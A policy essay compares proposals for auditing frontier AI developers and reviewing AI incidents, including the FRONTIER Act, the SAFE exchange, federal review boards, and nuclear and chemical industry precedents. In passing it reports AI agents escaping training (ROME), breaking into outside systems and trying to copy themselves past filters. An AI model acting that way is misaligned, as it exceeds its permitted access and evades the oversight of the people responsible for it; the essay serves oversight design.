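The bill in question is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It covers catastrophic risk, meaning roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It would create two kinds of audit:

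| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Question | Does the company follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
| Auditor | Any competent third party | An organisation with a federal licence |
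| Frequency | Yearly | At least every six months |

In both cases the developer hires the auditor. For the compliance audit, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. These rules are worth having, but they would not have fixed the auditing problem in Gujarat. Factory owners there did not need to tie the fee to a clean report, because they could hire a different auditor the following year. An AI developer could do the same.

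The bill has stronger rules for handling the findings. A licensed verifier must send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the company cannot negotiate over a finished draft before officials see it. The report must describe any material limit on access. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could order extra assessments "to reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which is close to a back-check. If a verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. Developers that break the verification rules would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

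The test for verifiers is less satisfactory. They must decide whether safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That requires more than engineering, because someone has to decide how many medical discoveries would justify a given chance of a mass-casualty attack. The bill leaves much of that decision to private firms, unless the Under Secretary's regulations narrow it.

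Verifiers would also have broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. An injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. No small audit firm could survive a billion-dollar claim, and few would take the work without this protection. But it leaves the loss of a licence as the main deterrent against a careless report. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the failure and recommended a sufficient remedy. This gives verifiers a reason to look hard for problems, and perhaps also to fill their reports with minor warnings in case one later matters.

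Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers the bill the most promising proposal to date on frontier AI risks. One of his reasons is that it licenses verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law, so the methods can change as the models do. This is a strong point, given how quickly models have outgrown AISI's cyber ranges. Relying on licensed verifiers also means that the scheme's quality depends on whom the Under Secretary licenses.

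Supporters of preemption want one set of national rules. Cosponsor Scott Peters, quoted by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, contrasts clear, uniform standards with a patchwork of fifty states' rules. Developers do benefit from having only one set of forms to complete. According to the sponsors' summary, states could still regulate businesses that use AI, so New York City's law on hiring tools, which applies to employers, should remain in force.

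The duty to hire a verifier begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client, so it never begins if the Under Secretary licenses nobody. The sponsors' summary mentions no matching delay for preemption, so states might lose the power to require audits well before federal audits start. A simple amendment could make preemption and the duty take effect at the same time.

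This is hypothetical for now because the bill is not law. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action since the bill was referred to two House committees on 23 July. In August, one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a September committee vote and for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). As of 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). At the end of September, Duball noted that Trump still opposed federal legislation.

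### Taking the choice of auditor away from developers

The proposal closest to Gujarat's reforms is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh. They want Congress to create a federal clearinghouse that would accredit audit firms against minimum standards, assign an auditor to each job, and pay for the audits with fees collected from the industry. Developers would still fund the audits but would no longer choose their auditors.

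They start from the premise that AI safety claims rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors the companies select. That leaves out government testers such as AISI, although those testers also need the developer's consent. They also argue that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Trump v. Slaughter*, have made federal agencies more partisan and less suited to direct technical oversight. Much the same worry leads Gadinis to prefer private auditors.

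But a federal clearinghouse would be open to the same political pressure. An administration that wanted to protect a favoured company could assign it a lenient auditor, or assign a strict one to its rival. Random assignment would help, since officials have less room to abuse a lottery than a discretionary choice, but they could still influence which auditors get accredited and so enter the lottery.

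The other weakness is that the fee scheme is opt-in. Companies confident of a good result will join, but those that most need an honest auditor may stay away. Governments could encourage companies to join by buying AI only from participants, and insurers could do so by offering participants lower premiums.

Brundage and colleagues focus on how deep an audit goes. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on secure access to non-public information. They want auditors to look beyond released products and examine how a company protects its models from theft, makes safety decisions, and uses unreleased models internally. Auditors who checked only the released product would miss a dangerous model that only the company's staff were using.

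Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1, the lowest, is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. Level 4, the highest, involves continuous verification designed to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They recommend Level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

Published levels would partly answer Desai's objection, because customers could see that one developer had bought a brief inspection and another a much deeper one. But they would not make auditors honest. An auditor in Gujarat could have reported a false reading and still labelled the audit "level four". The levels and the clearinghouse solve different problems, and a government could adopt both.

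### How much expertise would the government still need?

Financial auditing gives some idea of what supervising private auditors involves. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies. It employs roughly 900 people. In 46% of the audits that its inspectors reviewed in 2023, they found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board deliberately picks riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Even so, these were licensed professionals working to detailed standards in a mature field, and it took other accountants to find the gaps. (The board is legally a private non-profit body, which may be why Stein and colleagues counted so few public staff for company accounts.)

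An AI supervisor would have far fewer companies to cover, but its staff would need the same kind of skills as the auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could license a verifier only after finding that every element of its plan was adequate, including its benchmarks and methods. Officials who cannot tell 3,000 different test cases from 30 cases run 100 times are not qualified to make that finding. The bill allows panels of outside experts to advise on licences. Many of those experts will have worked for the developers or hope to, so officials would still need to know enough to question them.

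This might take roughly 10 to 70 specialists, most of them to repeat tests. Suppose five developers are large enough to need a verifier, and each receives two reports a year. If four specialists spend a month carefully reviewing each report, the reviews take 40 person-months a year, or three to four full-time staff. Stein and colleagues' interviewees estimated that the most demanding tests take 40 to 400 person-months per model. If the supervisor also repeats those tests on two models a year, it needs another 7 to 67 people.

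These numbers are guesses based on other guesses, but they suggest that using outside expertise saves a government less than it might hope. A government that supervises audits needs fewer people than one that does every audit itself, but their work is just as hard. A body with CAISSI's present budget could do the work at the lower end of the range if it did nothing else. The upper end would need something closer to AISI, which already has testers who can repeat a private auditor's work.

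They would also need access to the model. The FRONTIER Act entitles the Under Secretary to see unredacted verification reports and the materials supporting them, but it gives the verifier the right of access to systems and staff. To repeat a doubtful test, the Under Secretary would have to order another assessment, and could direct a licensed verifier to carry it out. Unless the regulations require a different verifier, the same firm could end up checking its own work.

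## What are the arguments for practitioner-led and for government-led incident review?

The usual worry about incident review is also that firms check their own work. According to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026), frontier developers largely control both the investigation of incidents involving their AI agents and what the public hears about them. They give outside groups such as METR and Redwood Research some access, but they set the scope, terms and timing of that work. The two main alternatives are for engineers from across the industry to review one another's failures, or for a public board to investigate them.

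### What the practitioners' case establishes

Supporters of practitioner-led review argue that practitioners understand the systems, hold the evidence, can act fast, and hear more candid accounts from colleagues than an enforcer would. But practitioners could contribute most of this as members of an investigation led by someone else. To justify putting practitioners in charge, supporters need to show that reviews get worse when someone else sets the scope and writes the findings.

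People who know an AI system well may find the cause of an incident faster than outsiders. Justin Philip Flores, a reader commenting on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, recalls the escape of ROME, an AI agent that Alibaba was training. A cloud firewall caught it, and the training team at first assumed it was an ordinary security breach. They traced the activity to their own agent only after matching the times in the firewall's log with their training records. An outside investigator who didn't know those records existed might have spent weeks looking for a human hacker.

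The best argument for letting practitioners lead is that choosing the right questions takes expertise, though experts need not work for the industry under review. AISI's testers, for example, would presumably have known to ask for the training records. ROME also shows the drawback of leaving the developer to report the findings. According to Flores, the escape appeared as an anecdote in a much longer research paper, and the media missed it for months.

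The premise about evidence is true but gives weaker support to practitioner-led review. In Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, Justin Boitano, a vice president at the chip company Nvidia, compares an agent's "harness" to an aircraft's flight recorder. The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, so it can record everything the agent does. Boitano wants cybersecurity experts to have access to these records after an accident. That is sensible, but few people think that having the flight recorder on its aircraft entitles an airline to run the crash investigation.

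A legislature can also let companies hold incident records without letting them choose which to keep. According to Representative Lieu's office, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026 would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including the model's parameters and its automatic activity logs. Without such a rule, a company that runs its own review can decide which logs are relevant and let the rest expire.

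Speed matters most in the first few hours, when somebody has to warn the agent's victims and cut off its access. Usually only the company running the agent can cut it off. But this is emergency response, and the review that follows takes weeks or months. Companies are sometimes slow in emergencies, too. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency, and the company learned of it in August. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI notified him on 10 September by sending its findings to a general government inbox.

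The remaining argument, candour, does bear on who should lead. The engineer who let the March update stand might tell other engineers, or a public body with no power to punish anyone, what she would keep from an enforcer. Candour is therefore a reason to keep enforcers out of the interview, but it doesn't settle whether the interviewer should come from industry.

Gabriel Accascina, who wrote the CircleID article, once reported his own mistake as a pilot to a confidential system run by NASA. While he was flying over California, another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction, and he entered airspace the controller had told him to avoid. He trusted the system because NASA could not punish him and had no commercial stake in the outcome. The FAA had also agreed to give pilots limited immunity for reporting promptly. An engineer facing a panel from rival companies would have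 less protection, and she might want a job at one of them.

### What SAFE would require

The fullest current plan for practitioner-led review is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance wrote the draft, among them Nvidia, Red Hat, Cisco, Hugging Face and CrowdStrike. The alliance includes more than 100 technology companies and other organisations, and launched in late July 2026 without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google (Cawley, 2026, *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened the draft to public comment on 4 August.

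Members would report an incident if an AI system got into or exploited another organisation's system without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected the probing was unauthorised. They would also report certain near misses. For each incident, they would have to keep the prompts, the record of the agent's steps and tool use, and the permissions and credentials involved.

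Under the draft, a company would have to report an incident even if its agent believed it was in a simulation. Without this requirement, a developer whose agent broke into a real company during a security test could classify the break-in as a misunderstanding and tell nobody.

Axios and Cybersecurity Dive give these deadlines:

| Deadline | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
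| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible data exposure |
| 4 business days | Send SAFE a first, confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Give an update on the fixes |

These deadlines are fairly demanding. If OpenAI had been a member and had learned of the Australian breach as late as Monday, 31 August, its first report to SAFE would have been due that Friday, 4 September, six days before the Australian prime minister says he heard. But a reporting deadline doesn't shorten the time a company takes to notice a breach, which in this case was at least a month.

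Security, legal and investigative constraints can also delay the 30-day report. Any company facing a lawsuit has a legal reason to say little. The draft would be stronger if someone outside the company had to approve the reason for any delay.

SAFE itself would then compare incidents, look for safeguards that keep failing, and recommend improvements. Its reviews would cover the model, tools, monitoring, suppliers and the people operating the system. Where appropriate, it could also publish tests, detection rules and model configurations that other companies could use directly. This is an advantage of having practitioners do the work. If a review finds that agents keep escaping through the same kind of badly configured internet connection, a detection rule that engineers can install that week will probably help more than a recommendation to be vigilant.

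According to the Linux Foundation, SAFE would be governed independently, with representatives from across the AI world, and no single vendor or part of the industry would control its findings. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers", so they would presumably hear about recurring problems but could not choose which incidents SAFE examined or overrule a decision to keep a finding private.

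SAFE was still a proposal at the start of September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, listed it as the current request for comments. Cybersecurity Dive wrote in August that it was unclear how much support the guidelines would get. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, SAFE could still collect reports from the organisations that their agents broke into, since one of these, Hugging Face, helped write the draft. The reports would show what an agent had done but not why, because the developer would keep the records that explain its behaviour.

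Even with full membership, SAFE would leave out many AI failures because it deals with security incidents. The retailer's hiring tool wrongly rejected applicants, which was not a security incident, so their cases would need some other kind of review.

### Can a private exchange protect people who speak?

SAFE has no formal safe harbour. A private alliance can promise that its staff will keep a report confidential, but only a government can grant immunity from a regulator or stop a court from ordering a company to produce a document. SAFE, the fullest plan for practitioner-led review, therefore needs government help to get people to talk, which practitioners are supposed to do better than governments.

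The alliance hopes that cybersecurity's habit of sharing information about threats will be enough. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share, though his optimism is to be expected because his company helped write the proposal. The habit may not carry over to AI incidents. A company that shares details of a cyberattack is usually the victim, and it looks responsible for warning others. A developer that reports its own agent breaking into a hospital is disclosing a failure of its own product, and its lawyers will be much more wary of sharing the details.

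Governments could offer a safe harbour for SAFE reports, similar to the pilots' immunity. Flores doubts that lawmakers or voters would accept this for AI companies after a summer of escapes. The comparison with pilots is also imperfect. Their immunity protects an individual who made an honest mistake, whereas a safe harbour for AI might protect a very large company that had saved money on security. One compromise would be to protect individual engineers but leave the company liable. This would encourage engineers to talk, but the company would still have a strong incentive to keep them away from the reviewers.

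### Rivals and customers as reviewers

Review by other companies is better than self-review, because Nvidia's engineers, for example, have less reason than OpenAI's to protect OpenAI's reputation. But outside reviewers can also have conflicts of interest. Nvidia sells chips to the large AI developers and may be reluctant to embarrass its best customers. Companies that sell alternatives to those developers' models may be tempted to embarrass them.

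Red Hat, which helped to draft SAFE, has already argued that the vulnerability in the Hugging Face break-in involved proprietary models, whereas open-weight models were critical to resolving the threat. That conclusion suits Red Hat commercially, because its business is built on open-source software. The alliance also describes open models as foundational to secure AI. Both may be right, but an investigator should not take a public position on the question before investigating. OpenAI might reasonably ask whether this group would use a review to examine the failure or to campaign against closed models.

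The alliance responds that SAFE would apply the same rules to open and proprietary systems and that no part of the industry would control it. Whether this works depends partly on who appoints the staff who read the confidential reports. If member companies lend the staff, a developer would be giving its most embarrassing records to people who will soon return to a competitor. SAFE could instead hire permanent staff and bar them from working on incidents that involve a former employer. That would cost more and make SAFE resemble a public agency without the legal powers.

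### The case for a public board

A government's main advantage is that it can compel people to give evidence. Senator Ed Markey's bill of September 2026 would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations that could subpoena witnesses. Its technical staff would include engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics experts. The president would appoint the board's five members to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three could belong to the same party. The board would work separately from enforcement and would not assign legal fault.

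This is close to the public investigation board that Dixon and Frase recommend, and it answers much of the practitioners' argument. The board would have experts, the people it interviewed would not be talking to an enforcer, and, unlike SAFE, it could demand the logs.

The board's remit would be narrow, however. As Johnson describes the bill, the board would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal computer systems or critical infrastructure. That would presumably exclude the breach in Australia, and it might exclude the attack on Hugging Face unless the board reviewed it under a separate power to examine weaknesses in the AI supply chain. The board would also look at near misses and gaps in federal regulation. A private exchange could study near misses, but it would have a conflict of interest over regulatory gaps, since its members might have to recommend stricter rules for themselves.

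The Schatz–Warner bill would instead create a permanent AI Safety Board. On 29 September, the day President Trump announced his voluntary accord, Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). His objection prevented quick passage but did not defeat the bill, and Warner said he would keep pushing it.

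Because that bill includes civil penalties, the AI Safety Board looks more like a regulator than an investigator. It would be in a stronger position to make companies fix problems, but engineers would again have a reason to keep quiet unless the law kept what they told investigators from the officials who seek penalties.

In July, Warner had proposed a milder approach to incidents. His Secure AI Development Act would require government tests of frontier models before release but make incident reporting voluntary, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). The bill text from Senator Warner's office (2026) puts an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board in the part about testing. A "board" in these bills can therefore mean a body that tests models, enforces rules, or investigates failures, and support for one kind doesn't imply support for the others.

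In November another bill, this one bipartisan, proposed a joint review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Lawmakers also proposed safeguards for the federal government's own AI agents. A combined board makes some sense because many of the summer's AI incidents were also computer break-ins, and investigators would need the same forensic skills for both, but it would be a poor fit for the hiring tool. All these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless it passes them first.

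The other argument for government-led review is independence from the industry. In a 16 September letter to Senate leaders, a coalition of advocacy groups said that AI companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. The groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, which posted the letter (ARI, 2026), asked for binding government standards and compulsory, independent audits. They did not ask for government to lead incident reviews, and an independent auditor can be private. But if companies cannot be relied on to disclose incidents fully, a review based only on what they choose to disclose will have the same gaps.

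### Who decides what counts as an incident?

Accascina accepts that industry should build SAFE and will do so faster than governments could. He objects that SAFE has no trusted public intermediary. In aviation, reports go to NASA, which is neither the regulator nor an airline. SAFE's draft gives that role to the participating organisations and mentions no international public institution.

This matters because whoever runs the system will define what an incident is, which evidence matters and how to classify the causes. Accascina compares SAFE with the private-sector-led system for managing internet names and addresses. The US government published its plans for that system in 1998, but the transition that settled its international standing came only in 2016. He thinks private leadership was a strength and the mistake was to assume legitimacy could come later. If SAFE's founders test it only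 among themselves, they will have settled the categories before people in other countries can take part.

A security engineer might reasonably define an incident as unauthorised access, because that is what security engineers deal with, but an applicant rejected by the hiring tool would define it differently. Choosing between these definitions is not a technical question, so expertise in machine learning gives nobody a special right to decide. A public body might choose badly too, and Markey's board would also be confined to hacks. But voters and courts have some way to challenge a public body, while the applicant has no obvious way to challenge SAFE.

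Accascina proposes that public-interest institutions such as the OECD, which already runs an AI incidents monitor, help design the categories and distribute the lessons, but without a veto or access to confidential reports. He also wants individual reports to stay confidential and the lessons to be public by default, with narrow, documented and time-limited exceptions. A company could correct errors and point out dangers, but it would not be the only judge of whether publication was safe. SAFE could make these changes without giving up much. But they wouldn't create any power to obtain evidence, so they address the objection about legitimacy better than the one about missing reports.

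### What if nobody else saw it?

Flores raises that second objection. Air traffic controllers can see a pilot enter the wrong airspace, so the pilot gains little by staying silent and may gain immunity by reporting. But an AI company can often be the only one that knows about an incident, so Flores asks what SAFE can offer to make it report. Accascina replies that SAFE would at least provide a common system of record, which is better than none. That is true, but it doesn't explain why a company would report.

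A better reply is that some incidents have witnesses besides the developer. When an agent breaks into another organisation, the victim may notice, as Hugging Face did, and so may a cloud provider, as happened with ROME. SAFE invites cloud companies and operators of critical infrastructure to take part, so it could learn of a break-in from one of them. A developer that expects this has more reason to report the incident first.

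Victims don't always notice that they have been harmed, and near misses inside a laboratory have no outside victim. If an agent tries to copy itself to another server and a filter stops it, only the developer's staff will know. Reports of near misses may be the most valuable, because they give a warning before anyone gets hurt, but near misses are also the easiest incidents to hide.

Government review has some of the same trouble, because a board with subpoena power cannot demand the records of an incident it has never heard of. The board also needs a law requiring companies to report incidents, penalties large enough to deter concealment, and some chance of catching companies that don't report. Confidential tips from staff, like those the EU AI Office now accepts, would help it catch them, as would unannounced checks of a sample of logs.

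### Regulatory capture

The classic objection to relying on a government authority is regulatory capture, in which special interests steer the authority's work towards private goals. The obvious way to do this is to offer officials money or jobs, but *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief by von Knebel for the Canadian AI institute Mila, describes two other routes that seem at least as likely in AI. In cultural capture, officials come to see people in the industry as part of their own group, defer to their status, or feel loyal to them. In information capture, companies overwhelm officials with complicated material or give them only the evidence that suits the company.

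A board investigating the hiring tool could suffer all three. One investigator might want a job at the software firm. Another might have studied with its chief engineer and find it hard to believe that she was careless. The firm might send 50,000 pages of logs with a summary, and a small team with a deadline would be tempted to rely on the summary.

Von Knebel notes that regulators without enough staff or money depend more on the companies they oversee. A review board with a budget like CAISSI's $10 million might have to borrow engineers and computers from the industry. The claim that governments lack competence therefore counts against government-led review, but only while legislators underfund the board.

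Capture is a strange argument for putting practitioners in charge, however, because the fear is that officials will gradually come to think like the industry, and practitioners already do. Peer reviewers belong to the same profession as the people under review, admire the same researchers and get their information from the same companies. A better version of the argument is that a captured public board can do more damage because people trust official reports. Readers will discount a favourable review by the company's peers, but a favourable government review may persuade journalists and legislators to stop investigating.

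The evidence on whether the prospect of industry jobs makes regulators more lenient is mixed. Some studies that von Knebel cites find that companies often prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, perhaps because toughness is a sign of competence. Other evidence suggests that commissioners who later join an industry become more supportive of it in their last year in office. If so, a board could bar investigators who are about to leave from working on cases involving likely employers, which would deter fewer recruits than a long ban on industry jobs.

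Who sits on an expert panel can also decide what it concludes. Only four of the 52 members of the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI were ethicists, and the group dropped proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens. The group was writing guidelines, but the same thing could happen to an incident report. If most members of a review board work in the industry, a finding the industry dislikes will need support from unusually brave practitioners.

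Peru's telecommunications and energy regulators publish a table of the comments they receive and explain why they accepted or rejected each one. A review board could adopt this simple safeguard for the corrections that a company requests to a draft report. If the cause given in the draft was a manager's decision to stop reading applications, and the cause given in the final version was "workflow factors", readers could see who had asked for the change and why the board agreed.

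### Politics and delay

A public board could also serve the government instead of the public. Markey's bill sets fixed terms and limits how many members can come from one party, but since *Trump v. Slaughter* a president can probably dismiss members before their terms end. A president could also leave seats empty. In January 2025, the new administration dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that reviewed major hacks. The board was then reviewing Chinese break-ins at American telecommunications companies.

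The industry experts on that panel did not protect it, because the government could still dismiss everyone. No president could dismiss SAFE's staff, but SAFE would still face pressure from its largest members, who could threaten to withdraw their money or stop reporting. A law could reduce, but not remove, the political risk to a government board by requiring it to publish its reports by a fixed date and by letting its permanent staff open an investigation when seats are vacant.

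Part of the worry about delay is that a government board would be slow to start. SAFE's draft appeared about a week after the alliance launched, while Markey's board would need a law, a budget, five nominations and five confirmations before its first case. Even after the board began work, a report published two years after a failure might concern a model that nobody uses anymore, because AI companies replace their models so often.

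Some findings stay useful after the model is replaced, such as the discovery that nobody was responsible for answering a recruiter's email. For those that don't, a public board could publish early findings in stages, as SAFE plans to do at 30 and 90 days. It could also let practitioners start the technical work at once, as long as they preserved everything and the board could later reopen their conclusions. Both kinds of review are slow if they aren't set up before the incident, and neither SAFE nor the proposed boards are fully set up yet.

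### Sharing the work

StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a proposal for Utah under which officials, developers and industry experts would investigate together when a generative AI system caused direct harm, including through biased decisions. They would look for root causes and leave enforcement aside. Michelle Sipics, a fellow at the Aspen Policy Academy training programme, wrote the proposal for the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office runs a regulatory sandbox, which exempts companies from some rules while they try out new products under supervision. Companies in the sandbox would also sign a pledge to share the findings publicly.

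This approach is attractive because Utah can offer companies an exemption in return for a pledge to accept an investigation. The state then doesn't have to rely on goodwill alone, and it can ask for the pledge before anything has gone wrong. The framework could also cover the hiring tool, which SAFE and Markey's board would not. But the pledge wouldn't bind companies outside the sandbox, which may include those with the most to hide.

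Twenty-six members of the House of Representatives, including seven Republicans, plan a looser form of incident review through the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which they launched in November. After a security incident, the caucus would gather developers, independent experts and officials to brief lawmakers and help find solutions, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). Such a meeting could happen within days, which is useful, but it would be a poor substitute for an investigation because developers would choose what to include in their briefings.

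Joint review is easy when everyone agrees, but it needs a rule for disagreements. Suppose Utah's investigators conclude that the software firm released the March update without testing it, and the firm's engineers insist that the retailer's cut-off was the cause. If the report needs everyone's approval, the firm has a veto. If Utah's officials write the final version, the government is leading the review with expert help, and the engineers can publish their disagreement alongside it. The parties need to choose between these arrangements before the first incident, because afterwards the firm will know which one it prefers.

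## How has industry-led incident review worked in other industries?

Other industries have differed on who writes the final version, and five American schemes cover most of the range. Companies own two, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which Accascina reported his mistake over California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents with help from the companies involved. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which lasted from 2022 to January 2025, put officials and industry executives on one panel.

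| Scheme | Who leads | Power to compel evidence | What the public sees | If a company ignores the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (before 2002) | A trade association | None | The codes, with no outside check on members | Gentle pressure; expulsion in theory |
| INPO | Nuclear utilities | None in law, but members must admit reviewers | No plant reports or ratings | Pressure from other chief executives, higher premiums, suspension |
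| Aviation Safety Reporting System | NASA | None | Reports without names | Nothing directly |
| NTSB | A federal board | Subpoenas | The full report and much of the evidence | Nothing directly, though a regulator may act |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Officials and industry experts | None | Its reports | Nothing directly |

Practitioners lead only the first two. Aviation is the usual model for proposals about AI incidents, but practitioners work in both of its schemes without leading either.

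### Responsible Care: a code without penalties

American chemical companies launched Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The main trade association made all its members adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce their waste but didn't specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year, its chief executive signed the result, and nobody outside checked it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

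Responsible Care is a good test of whether companies change when only their peers ask them to. Researchers could measure its effects unusually well because most chemical companies never joined and the government was already collecting pollution data from both members and non-members. The program did not investigate accidents, so it does not show how well practitioners find causes.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted releases of 246 chemicals by toxicity, dividing the pounds released of each chemical by the smallest spill that a company must report to the government. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a plant that released 10 pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of the alcohol would score 10 for the arsenic and 1 for the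 alcohol, or 11 in total.

Large plants pollute more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. King and Lenox therefore estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit, separately for each narrow branch of the industry and each year. They measured a plant's relative performance as the gap between its actual emissions and this estimate. They then averaged these gaps across each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and compared how fast members and non-members improved.

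Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox were cautious about the second finding because the difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared each company only with itself, before and after it joined or left. But few companies joined or left after 1990, so this comparison relied on little data. Members might also have reported their emissions more honestly than others, which would make them look dirtier. King and Lenox were more confident in saying that they had found no sign of a benefit.

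In a later study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger objected that companies choose whether to join, so members may differ from non-members in other ways that affect pollution. To address this, they used the fact that a company joins as a whole. If local pressure forces a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, joining Responsible Care then costs the company less, so its plant in Louisiana is more likely to end up in the programme for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. They used such differences to compare similar plants inside and outside the programme, 2,735 in all, from 1988 to 2001.

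On average, membership did not reduce pollution per employee. In several versions of the analysis, it raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7–9%, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's normal progress. Before adjustment, however, members' pollution fell faster than non-members' in the 1990s, by 11.8% a year compared with 2.6%. The conclusion depends heavily on the adjustments, including an assumption that cleaner technology at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up another plant in the same company. Still, the two studies used different methods, and neither found that the programme worked.

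Companies could gain from membership without doing much. King and Lenox suggest that a shared code makes it harder for outsiders to tell a careful company from a careless one. After an accident, a careless member can also point to its membership as evidence of good intentions. The industry replied that it had since modernised its management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, 2002). Both studies cover the years before outside certification, so they don't show whether certification helped.

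### INPO: peer review with a regulator behind it

The nuclear utilities founded INPO ten years before Responsible Care, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. A presidential commission had told the industry to set and police its own standards. INPO describes how it does this in its part of *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), published by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). About every two years, a team that includes engineers from other companies' plants visits each station and compares what it sees with written standards covering 15 areas of work. The utility receives a detailed report and a numerical score, and INPO later checks that the utility has fixed the problems.

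This takes a lot of people. INPO has about 375 staff. Utilities lend it roughly a third of its technical staff for 18 to 24 months at a time, and in 2025 they expected to send another 650 people for short visits. INPO's budget is about $110 million, 11 times CAISSI's, and nearly all of it comes from INPO's 22 members.

INPO also reviews incidents. In February 1990, for example, it warned all utilities about a type of relief valve that had caused problems at several plants because its nozzles were badly adjusted. Engineers at other plants could then check their valves before one failed. Practitioner-led review works best in cases like this, because it takes an engineer to see that small faults at different plants have the same cause, and other engineers can act on the warning immediately.

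According to slides published by CSIS, a think tank, member utilities challenged INPO during its first five years, until senior executives reviewed the organisation and gave it more authority. If a utility now ignores a serious finding, INPO's chief executive raises it with the utility's chief executive, then with its board, and can ultimately suspend the utility's membership.

Suspension is a serious threat because INPO membership affects a utility's insurance. INPO sends its reports to the utilities' collective insurer, and its ratings affect premiums. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Federal law also makes reactor owners share the cost of a very large accident at anyone's plant. Each utility therefore has a direct financial interest in how carefully the others behave, which no chemical company had to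 the same degree.

The NRC backs up the insurer and can close a plant. INPO tells utilities to report violations of federal rules themselves and makes sure the NRC finds out if they don't. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

### The price of INPO's secrecy

People who live near a reactor cannot read INPO's report on it. INPO argues that publicity would make plant staff defensive and that utilities would go back to doing only the legal minimum. Both fears are reasonable, but the secrecy also limited what the regulator published. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), by Congress's auditors, found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC had decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the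 industry privately. One of these cases involved the relief valves. The public did not get these warnings, although the plants' own reports of such events were generally available. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices whether or not INPO had covered the subject.

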